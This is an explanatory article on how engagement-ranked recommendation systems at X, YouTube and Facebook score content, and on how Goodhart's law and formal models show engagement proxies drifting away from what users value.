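# How the optimisation targets of recommendation and content systems diverge from human values

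## How a recommendation system ranks content and what it is told to maximise

A recommendation system is software that selects and orders items for each user. The items may be social media posts, videos, songs, products in an online shop or adverts, and there are far more of them than anyone could look through. In early 2023, Twitter (renamed X that July) received roughly 500 million posts a day, and a phone screen has room for only a handful. The system usually chooses what to show by giving each candidate item a ranking score for that user and putting the highest-scoring items at the top.

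Platforms choose what the number represents. On most large social platforms, it represents how much engagement an item is predicted to get. Engagement is recorded behaviour towards an item: a click, a like, a reply, a share, or time spent looking at it. Ordering items this way is called engagement ranking. A related aim is efficiency, getting the most measured result from a given resource, such as engagement per item shown or clicks per advertising dollar. Slots near the top of a feed and advertisers' budgets are both limited, so platforms and advertisers want to know how much they get from each.

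Engagement and efficiency are proxy objectives, measurable quantities that a system maximises in place of the things its designers or users care about, which are harder to define and measure. These human-centred values include satisfaction on reflection (whether a user is glad, the next morning, of the hour spent scrolling), the accuracy of what people read, fairness between groups (in who sees a job advert, for example), diversity of sources and subjects, autonomy (whether users have a real say in what reaches them), and trust in the platform and in the other people on it. These values can conflict. A more varied feed may be less satisfying for some people, and there is no agreed way to weigh variety against satisfaction, so there is no known correct score that platforms could compute instead.

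Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are what people's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want or value when asked. Engagement ranking relies almost entirely on revealed preferences. Neither is a fully reliable guide to what people want. People slow down to look at a car crash without wanting to see more crashes, and they tell surveys that they want long investigative articles but never open one.

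Firms still have practical reasons for choosing engagement. The data cost almost nothing to collect because the servers already record each tap. Twitter's engineering account of its 2023 system reported that it delivered over 150 billion posts to devices a day, and a survey asking people whether they were glad to have seen a post could cover only a tiny fraction of those. Engineers can also test a new version quickly by giving it to a random share of users and comparing likes and return visits within days, whereas a loss of trust may take years to appear and is not recorded in the database. Engagement also roughly tracks revenue, since people who stay longer see more adverts. Sol Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* places the ranking system at the core of the company's monetization strategy.

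Firms also say that engagement and satisfaction rise together. On the blog of TensorFlow (2019), Google's machine learning library, Twitter reported that people were more satisfied, by both its metrics and its user surveys, when the best posts came first, and that they had more conversations and were more likely to come back. This may well be true, but it compares a ranked timeline with an unranked one, so it doesn't show whether another way of ranking would have satisfied people more. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a reason to doubt that engagement and satisfaction keep rising together as the optimisation gets stronger.

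### One request, step by step

X's recommendation system is the easiest to examine because the company has published much of it, starting on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found that it was a standard engagement-prediction system of the kind most major platforms run, so the description below is a fair guide to how other feeds work in outline, though not necessarily in detail.

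When a user opened Twitter's default feed, "For You", in March 2023, the system first gathered about 1,500 candidate posts from a pool of hundreds of millions. On average, half came from accounts the user followed and half from accounts they didn't. The posts from followed accounts were first ranked by a logistic regression, a small model that needed little computation. It added up weighted signals about each post and converted the total into a probability. Twitter said the most important signal was the output of another model, Real Graph, which predicted how likely two users were to engage with each other. Twitter also admitted that it had last trained the logistic regression several years earlier.

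Twitter found posts from strangers in two ways. The first, which supplied about 15% of the home timeline, searched the network of follows and reactions for posts that had drawn engagement from people the user followed or people with similar tastes. The second supplied a larger share and used embeddings, lists of numbers that place users and posts in a common space so that software can measure how close they are. Twitter's best-known embedding sorted the network into about 145,000 communities and placed each post according to which communities were liking it. Engagement therefore influenced which posts were selected before any scoring began, and a post that nobody had reacted to was hard to place by this method.

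(Accounts of the order differ slightly. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, put the light model after the pool of 1,500. Twitter's own description has it inside the gathering stage, and Twitter was in a position to know.)

The candidates then went to the heavy ranker, a neural network with about 48 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It used thousands of facts about the user, the author and the post to estimate ten probabilities for each candidate, each the chance that the user would take a particular action, such as liking the post, reposting it or replying. The system then multiplied each probability by a weight, added up the results and sorted the candidates by the total.

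After the sort, filters and rules adjusted the list. ByteByteGo's *How does Twitter recommend “For You” Timeline in 1.5 seconds?* describes their purpose as keeping authors and content varied, so that one prolific account or one subject doesn't fill the screen. Finally, the system mixed in adverts and suggestions of accounts to follow.

Twitter ran this sequence about 5 billion times a day. Each run took under 1.5 seconds on average and used 220 seconds of processor time, spread across many machines. Applying a large neural network to hundreds of millions of posts every time somebody opens an app would take too much computation, so a smaller model first discards most of them. The large network never scores the discarded posts, however much the user might have valued them. Twitter's *Splitnet architecture for ad candidate ranking* describes the same arrangement for adverts, with a light model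 passing its top candidates to a heavier one.

### The weighted sum

The formula at the centre is short:

score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

The sum has a term for every action the network predicts. Narayanan called the formula's publication a first for a major social platform. He also noticed that the formula wasn't in the code, because Twitter changed the weights so often that it stored them separately. Twitter therefore had to publish them separately, and it had already revised the published file once by the time he wrote. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the revised values, including 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

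An invented example shows what these numbers do. Post A is the sort of thing people answer. The network gives a certain user a 2% chance of replying to it, a 1% chance of reposting it and a 5% chance of liking it. Post B is the sort of thing people tap and move on from, with a 0.5% chance of a reply, 2% of a repost and 20% of a like. Leaving out the other actions, post A scores

13.5 × 0.02 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.025 = 0.305

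and post B scores

13.5 × 0.005 + 1.0 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.0675 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.1875.

Post A ranks first by a wide margin. In August 2026, X published a new reply weight of 5.0, with the repost and like weights unchanged from 2023.

| | Reply | Repost | Like | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.305 | 0.135 |
| Post B | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.1875 | 0.145 |

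Post B now ranks higher, although the user, the posts and the network's predictions are unchanged. With these probabilities, the order flips once the reply weight drops below about 5.7.

Li and Gao distinguish predicting what a user will do, which is a forecasting task, from setting how much each reaction counts, which is a judgement the platform makes. Engineers can check a forecast by waiting to see whether people reply. They have no similar way to check whether a reply should count as much as 27 likes, as it did under the revised 2023 weights, or 10, as in August 2026. A firm can test which weights bring the most return visits and adopt those, but that relies on a judgement that return visits are what matters. A better neural network doesn't remove the need for judgement either, because it just makes the feed follow the chosen weights more closely.

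The additive form is a choice that lets enough predicted likes make up for missing replies at a fixed rate. Li and Gao regard this as one way misinformation gains exposure.

### What X has published since

The word "weights" can cause confusion because it has two meanings. Ranking weights are the few dozen numbers in the formula above, while model weights are the millions of learned parameters inside the neural network. X has published the two on different terms.

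In 2023 Twitter released the ranking weights and much of the code but withheld the learned parameters and the training data. *awesome twitter algo*, igorbrigadir's guide to the release, notes that the safety and advertising components were also left out. The gaps made the code easy to misread. Fortune (2023) reported that many people seized on a label called "author_is_republican", though nothing in the upload indicated how the company used it. Messing thought the release was heavily redacted but saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic.

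The second release came on 20 January 2026, ten days after X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised it. Musk also promised a new release every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). The predictions now came from a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the Grok model of Musk's company xAI. The newsletter post *X just open sourced its algorithm* quotes the developers as saying they had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The system still used a weighted sum, but X left the weights out of the release, citing security.

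In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, objected that the release gave an impression of openness without making a real audit possible. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social platforms, had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. He also told Engadget that the 2023 version counted actual likes and replies, whereas the new one estimates how likely they are. But according to Twitter's own account, the 2023 network already output probabilities. The new version differs in that a single learned model does much of what engineers used to specify by hand. Thickstun's worry that this moves decisions out of the engineers' own sight seems a better objection than Lazzaroni's point about probabilities.

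Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, found the January code readable but impossible to run. An update on 15 May 2026 partly addressed the complaint, and Bessi counted 187 changed files and more than 18,000 new lines in it. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) lists a pipeline that outsiders could run from end to end, plus components for adverts and for analysing post content, but the ranking weights were still missing.

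They arrived on 13 August 2026, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian account of the release, gives most of the numbers, and a table in Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) agrees with them and fills in a few more:

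| Predicted action | Ranking weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20.0 |
| Reply, quote, or share by private message | 5.0 each |
| Following the author | 4.0 |
| Repost | 1.0 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second |
| Visiting the author's profile | 0.0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
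| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234.0 |

Two weights differ notably from 2023. A certain kind of profile visit was then weighted at 12.0, according to Landian News' list, nearly as much as a reply. The nearest equivalent now has a weight of zero. Viewing time, however, has gained a weight. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased to find no sign of it in the formula, arguing that rewarding it amplifies trashy content that people stare at but would never endorse. Its weight is small, but ten predicted seconds of viewing add 0.04 on the raw arithmetic, more than post A got from its likes.

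After the release, people divided the weight on a report (234) by the weight on a like (0.5) and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) also presented the weights as points per action. On 14 August X's developers corrected this in a note added to the code, which explained that the weights multiply the probability that one particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have already done it. According to Antipov's account of the note, a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so it needs a very large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. If a post has a 5% chance of a like and a report is exactly a thousand times less probable, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012. The penalty rises quickly for viewers the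 model rates as more likely to report the post. A report probability of about one in 1,700 would cancel Post A's entire August score of 0.135.

Each weight partly reflects what X thinks an action is worth and partly serves to bring rare and common actions onto a comparable scale. Nobody outside the company can separate the two without knowing how often each action occurs. Copying a link may have 40 times the weight of a like because X values it highly or because hardly anyone does it, and presumably both are true.

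### Adjustments after the sum

After computing the sum, X makes several adjustments to the ranking, according to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author traced a request through the August code with the help of AI. The first post by an author keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. X can also raise one post from a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, to give new authors some chance of an audience. The last step reorders posts to spread out similar ones, which Antipov interprets as X deliberately giving up some ranking score for variety.

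Diversity and a fair chance for newcomers matter enough to X that its engineers wrote code for them. But that code only adjusts a list already ranked by predicted engagement, and somebody had to choose the size of each adjustment by hand.

In one documented choice of this kind, X decided in July 2026 to favour posts by "mutuals", people who follow each other. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, thought the change should never have been necessary. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* shows that the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for an original post by a mutual. If post A came from a mutual, its August score would rise from 0.135 to 0.435, putting it back above post B. A mutual's post gains almost nothing if the user is unlikely to reply, so the change favours conversation more than friendship.

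X has kept changing the weights. Peter Mick, a user who reads each new version of the code with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight of a like was 0.708 by early December 2026. If the reply and repost weights have not changed, post B's lead over post A widens, with scores of 0.187 and 0.145. Mick also reports that the penalty for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and then −55.72. The first two increases are exactly 10% and the last is almost exactly 5%. These round percentages suggest trial and error, though X may have based the changes on analysis. Mick also describes a new label for posts that fish for replies, which would remove any credit for the replies the model predicts. Mick could not confirm that this rule was live because one switch is missing from the public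 code.

### What the published code leaves out

Narayanan argued in 2023 that studying the effects of such a system requires its configuration, its learned models, and an understanding of the feedback loop in which the system's choices shape the behaviour data it then learns from. The August 2026 release supplies much of the configuration but less of the learned models. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run the ranker themselves. They can, but the runs Antipov describes use reduced versions and synthetic data. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory, lists the live model's parameters among the omissions, along with the advert auction and several of the cut-offs that decide when a safety rule applies. An outsider can therefore see that a reply counts ten times as much as a like, but cannot work out why a given post reached a given person.

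The feedback loop is even harder to analyse, because a post's reach isn't proportional to its score. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by between two and four. Narayanan explained that this didn't necessarily multiply their audience by the same amount, as many readers had assumed it did. A higher score brings some extra views, and the reactions to those views, or the lack of them, affect later scores. The final gain could be smaller than double or larger than fourfold, depending on the post and the user. Only the company could know the actual gain, and only if it had run the experiment.

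It is also unclear whether the public code is the code that X's servers run. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July 2026 to publish the company's entire code base after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matches the running code. Until those reviewers report, readers have to rely on X's word that it does. Messing's impression in 2023 that the code was authentic is some evidence, but it concerned a system that X has since replaced.

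### How researchers measure the effects

Since the code can't settle what a system does to people, researchers study the effects directly. Two of their three main methods are audits and field experiments. An audit records what a system shows people and compares it with a baseline, often a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Audits are good at measuring amplification, which is how much more exposure an item gets under a ranking than under the baseline. They provide little evidence of how that exposure affects people, and the measured amplification depends on the baseline, since a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. A field experiment randomly assigns real users to different versions of a system and compares the outcomes. Li and Gao cite the best-known case, in which Guess and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users to a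 chronological feed during the 2020 US election. Because assignment is random, any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from the feed. But such experiments usually last only weeks or months, and they change the feed for some people while everyone else, including the people writing the posts, keeps the old one. A small or null result for individuals therefore doesn't rule out a larger effect on the network as a whole.

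The third method is simulation. A researcher rebuilds the system in software, fills it with artificial users and changes one part at a time. Li and Gao chose it because, in their view, neither audits nor field experiments can alter a single component inside the algorithm. That is mostly true for outsiders, but a platform can do so at any time by changing one weight for a random set of users. The weakness of a simulation is that its users behave as the researcher has specified. Li and Gao fitted theirs to a collection of posts from the 2024 US election, so the starting point is based on real data, but they still had to assume how people would respond to a scoring rule that X has never used.

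## Why a measurable target stops tracking what people value

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits the later, popular wording about measures that become targets to Strathern in 1997. The same paper gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that each tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed and supply more tails.

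Platforms had a sensible reason to target engagement, since people generally reply to and watch more of what they like. This holds for ordinary posts, but a ranking system searches hundreds of millions of posts for the few with the highest predicted engagement, and the relationship between engagement and liking may be quite different among those.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures that Goodhart's law covers into four variants, which often occur together.

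In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so picking the items with the highest proxy scores also picks items with a lot of noise. A video about a celebrity's divorce may hold viewers for three minutes partly because it interests them and partly because they are waiting for a promised revelation. The videos with the longest viewing times will tend to be above average in both respects. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as the most fundamental because it affects every inexact measure.

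*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship to what people value no longer holds. Among people who use a video app for ten to forty minutes a day, those who watch more may well enjoy it more. If the app raises someone's use to four hours, the extra time may come out of sleep, which no amount of data on lighter users would have shown.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a platform raises a measure without changing what used to produce it. Once a site introduces autoplay, for example, a second video plays unless the viewer stops it, whereas before the viewer had to choose it. Watch time goes up, but each minute is weaker evidence of interest than it was before. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who improves test scores by altering the marks.

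In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people work out what the platform measures and supply it to serve their own aims. For example, someone who wants more reach for a page asks its followers to comment "yes" if they love their mothers. X's new label for posts that fish for replies defends against this.

Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. A platform can use statistics to correct for ordinary noise, and data from a wider range of users helps with extremal failures, but neither does much about creators who change tactics as soon as the formula changes.

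### How much value a unit of engagement buys

An invented example shows how large the regressional effect can be. Suppose a post's engagement, E, is the sum of its value to the reader, V, and its temptation, T, meaning whatever makes people tap or linger without being glad of it afterwards. Both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero, but V has a variance of 1 and T has a variance of 3. They are independent, so a valuable post is neither more nor less likely than any other to be tempting.

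The variances of independent quantities add up, so engagement has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. A post two standard deviations above average therefore has E = 4, which puts it in the top 2 or 3% of all posts. Its expected value is

expected V = Cov(V, E) / Var(E) × E = 1/4 × 4 = 1.

The other 3 points are temptation. If the platform could have selected on value just as strictly, it would have found a post with V = 2, so using the proxy has lost half of the available benefit. It still hasn't done any harm, because each extra point of engagement here raises expected value by a quarter of a point.

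*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because the platform can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score. The discount is less useful for a feed, because dividing every post's engagement by four gives better estimates of value but leaves the posts in the same order. The order changes only if the platform knows that engagement is a noisier measure of value for some kinds of post than for others. If temptation had a variance of 1 among cooking tutorials, dividing their engagement by two would be correct, and a tutorial with E = 3 (expected value 1.5) should rank above a gossip item with E = 4 (expected value 1). Finding such differences requires measuring value separately from engagement.

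Things get worse if the most tempting posts also tend to be the least valuable. Let the covariance of value and temptation be c. Then Cov(V, E) = 1 + c and Var(E) = 4 + 2c, so

expected V = (1 + c) / (4 + 2c) × E.

With these variances, the covariance c can't go below about −1.73, so the denominator stays positive and the sign depends on 1 + c. When c is below −1, each extra point of engagement lowers expected value, so a platform that optimises harder makes its users worse off.

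| Covariance of value and temptation | Engagement two standard deviations above average | Expected value of that post |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 3.46 | 0.58 |
| −1 | 2.83 | 0.00 |
| −1.5 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

This condition is hard to meet. A covariance of −1 here means a strong correlation, about −0.58, and the reversal is possible only if temptation varies more from post to post than value does. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a reason to think that temptation is the larger part of what systems learn. Fast emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent across people than considered judgements, so they are easier to predict, and a system trained to predict behaviour will favour them. This argument from psychology is plausible, but it doesn't include estimates of the two variances. Audits that compare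 feeds with what users say they value come closer to providing them.

The normal distribution may also make the example look too safe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often very large errors occur. Long tails favour a harmful outcome. On a feed, a long tail would mean that a few posts are far more tempting than the rest, and a system that sorts through hundreds of millions of posts is good at finding those few. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without assuming that goal and error are independent, the assumption that kept the first row of the table harmless.

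### When people watch more than they want to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe the conflict between value and temptation as one within the user, whereas the discussion so far has treated them as two properties of a post. They compare it to a party where a guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping that somebody would move it out of reach.

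Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who looks at one item after another and has two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. If it appeals, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item while it is interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. Each item also takes up time that would have been worth W elsewhere.

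A visit then has two parts. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the user gains v − W from each. After that the reflective self has had enough, but it can't leave until the impulsive self loses interest, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. These bring no value and cost W each. So

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and stays away if it expects welfare to be negative. With W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, the formulas give the following:

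| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that can observe only the middle column and vary only moreishness will set moreishness to 5/6, where the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the user ends up gaining nothing whatever the values of v and q, provided the content is initially worth the user's time. If the platform raises moreishness any further, the user quits, so the company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero.

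If the platform instead raises q to 0.9 by making its content interesting for longer, and leaves moreishness at zero, the average visit is again ten items. But welfare is now 10, so this feed is worth a great deal to its users, while the other was worth nothing.

Moreish content can be good for people, because content that appeals to the impulsive self may also please the reflective self. If v in the example rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, welfare increases until p is about 0.55, then falls to zero at about 0.9, where engagement peaks. Engagement is therefore a good guide to welfare only until p reaches about 0.55.

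Kleinberg and colleagues also work out when maximising engagement produces a different feed from maximising welfare. When it does, the engagement-maximising feed either is more moreish or holds people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. The second possibility doesn't involve the impulsive self. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

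This analysis depends on some strong simplifications. The model assumes that every item is an independent draw from the same fixed supply and that tastes don't change with use, so nobody forms a habit. It takes the reflective self's view as what the person really wants, which not everyone will accept. It also assumes that users know their own weaknesses well enough to predict whether a visit will be worthwhile. Without that assumption the outcome is worse, because people who underestimate p would keep coming back even when visits left them worse off. The company in the model, however, wants only to make its users happy, and it fails because it treats their behaviour as a measure of what they want.

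### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a divided self. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The system's objective includes only some of these attributes. Increasing an omitted attribute doesn't improve the system's score, so the system reduces it whenever that frees resources for an included one. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

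"Consequences of Misaligned AI" uses the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each is represented by a number, and overall value is the sum of the four. Their squares can't add up to more than 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The designers include revenue and engagement quality in the system's objective but leave out diversity and well-being because they are hard to measure.

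Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16 (these starting figures are invented). As the system shifts resources evenly from the omitted pair to the measured pair, the total climbs to 20, with all four at 5. It then falls, returning to 16 when the two pairs have swapped values, and ends at about 14.1 with diversity and well-being at zero. The objective, which is the sum of the measured pair, rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1. Anyone who checked early, while the total was still rising, would have been right to call the project a success.

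The paper's main theorem is more alarming because the loss it describes has no limit. The theorem requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very far. The example above loses only 1.9 points because nothing in it can go below zero. Diversity on a real feed also has a floor, since a feed can't be less varied than one that repeats a single subject, but trust between people may be able to fall further.

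The theorem also assumes that the designers set one objective and never revise it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, each round of revision leaves people better off if three conditions hold. The designers must put into the objective whatever people currently care about most, the system must waste nothing, and it must change the world slowly compared with the pace of the revisions.

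Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar show in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) that engagement can be a misleading measure of what people value, even when they choose sensibly. In their model, most users prefer popular content and a minority prefers niche content, and the platform doesn't know at first which group a user belongs to. The platform shows several items at once, and the user picks the best one or does something else. The platform records the choice but not how much the user enjoyed it.

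A jazz fan who tolerates chart pop might play 90% of the pop songs and 92% of the jazz records recommended to her, but enjoy the jazz five times as much. The engagement data would show only the difference of two percentage points. A platform that maximises engagement therefore has little reason to risk recommending jazz, and may never learn how much she prefers it.

The remedy in the model is to show a niche item alongside the popular ones at the start. People with popular tastes ignore it and lose almost nothing, while the jazz fans pick it and so reveal their taste. Besbes and colleagues find that, as the platform plans further ahead, this policy comes close to the best possible utility and the best possible engagement at once. The size of the gain depends on the model's assumptions, especially how much more the minority enjoys its niche and whether the platform can show several items together.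 An app that plays one video at a time can't use this remedy. But the model shows that a significant loss of value can be barely visible in the engagement figures.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Companies do revise their objectives. YouTube originally chose its suggested videos to increase views, which in practice meant clicks. In August 2012 it announced that this had rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that kept people watching, and it gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. Since March, its suggestions had instead favoured videos that would increase the time a viewer spent on YouTube, including time spent on later videos. YouTube extended the principle to search in a further announcement, which Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* dates to October.

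Clicks had failed as a target mainly in the adversarial way, because uploaders controlled the title and thumbnail, which were most of what anyone saw before clicking. In a later account, YouTube describes a tennis fan who looks for Wimbledon highlights and clicks on video after video of people in their bedrooms talking about the match, with each click counted as a view. Watch time is harder to fake because it depends on what viewers do after they have seen some of the video, but creators still tried. Some made their videos shorter so that more people would finish them, and others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this might backfire.

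According to the later account, views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube added watch time to the system, and the company went ahead anyway. This is decent evidence that it was willing to accept a fall in a prominent metric. It is less clear whether viewers gained. In its 2012 announcement, YouTube argued that people who watched more were happier, but Kleinberg and colleagues show that this inference is unsafe. It also said that more watching would bring its partners more revenue.

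It isn't certain that people watched more at first. YouTube reported an immediate rise in viewing time across the site. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that views and total time on the site had fallen, while the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. If views fell by a fifth, that rise would still leave total viewing down by about 7%. Both accounts could be true, though, because the figures come from different sources and may cover different periods, and time on the site presumably included time spent looking for something to watch. YouTube later told Business Insider, in *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, that watch time had risen by 50% a year since the change, but smartphone use and many other things were also growing in those years, so this doesn't show much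 about the effect of the ranking.

Watch time also turned out to be flawed, because it counts time people spend on videos they don't value. In YouTube's later account, the writer, who helped build the system, admits to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", and uses a model to predict the ratings of everyone who doesn't answer.

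One result in the account supports the company's side. In 2015, YouTube noticed that sensational tabloid videos were appearing on people's homepages and began to demote them. It found that over two and a half months, this raised watch time by 0.5% compared with placing no limits on such videos, so the videos had been doing badly even by the measure the system was maximising. They probably held people's attention on the day but put them off over the following weeks.

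### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 change to News Feed is harder to reconcile with the hope that a better proxy will solve the problem, because the company described the new proxy as a step towards what people value. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* that ranking would be more about connecting with people and less about "consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. He predicted that the remaining time would be more valuable and that this would be good for business over the long term (quoted in Mobile Marketing Magazine, *Facebook overhauls news feed to prioritise family and friends over brands*).

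Documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 add another motive. Users had been commenting, liking and resharing less, and charts of the decline worried the company, according to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Staff had put together the first version of the new metric in just over a month, according to an internal note of 21 December 2017 that CNN Business also reported. A company can want more conversation both because it is good for people and because the numbers are down, but the two motives lead to different tests of success, and those charts would have shown only a fall in the numbers.

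The metric gave points to each type of interaction. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the list:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how the two people knew each other. Before this adjustment, ten long comments counted for as much as 300 likes, whether the commenters were congratulating a new mother or insulting one another.

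Since 2017, Facebook had counted emoji reactions five times as much as likes because posts with many reactions kept people more engaged, according to Merrill and Oremus (2021) in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. One of the five new reactions was an angry face, which Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use on posts they didn't like, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. Anyone who followed this advice gave a post they disliked five times as much credit as a like would have.

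Publishers noticed the effects within the year. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, had complained about the success of a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The post had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about self-care and animals had trouble reaching people. Peretti blamed the new metric. The Journal pointed out that BuzzFeed had a vested interest because it had built its business on posts that spread on Facebook.

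A 2019 outside report, summarised by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive subjects such as abortion, religion and guns, and that the angry reaction dominated many pages. By April 2019, some of Facebook's own researchers suspected that something was wrong, according to a news story carried by Canal Meio. Staff proposed cutting the weight of emoji reactions that year, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment and did not reduce the weight to one and a half likes until 2020. It later set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, which had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog summary of the Washington Post's reporting.

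Facebook disputes that it adopted the metric carelessly. A spokeswoman told CNN that the metric wasn't a "sea change", since the company had always used likes, comments and shares, and that considerable research and testing came before the launch. Another spokesperson, quoted in a story carried by Canal Meio, said the company kept refining the formula in response to research and user feedback. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, gave a fair description of adversarial Goodhart when he told the Post that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and he said Facebook had a team to deal with it.

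Much of the evidence against the metric is weaker than its fame suggests. A critic of the company chose which documents to leak, and neither Peretti's complaint nor the 2019 report shows which posts would have done well under the old formula in the same angry year. The finding about the angry reaction is stronger evidence. If Facebook could cut the reaction's weight to zero without reducing engagement, then it had spent about three years using a bad number, not trading value for engagement on that signal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee requires revisions that come quickly compared with the changes the system makes, and a last-minute retreat in 2019 came too late to meet that condition.

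### Whether retention corrects the errors

Defenders of engagement ranking can point out that engagement carries some information about value in all of the models. In the worked example where value and temptation are independent, posts two standard deviations above the mean on engagement have an expected value of 1, while posts picked at random average zero. A platform that discarded its behavioural data would not be helping its users.

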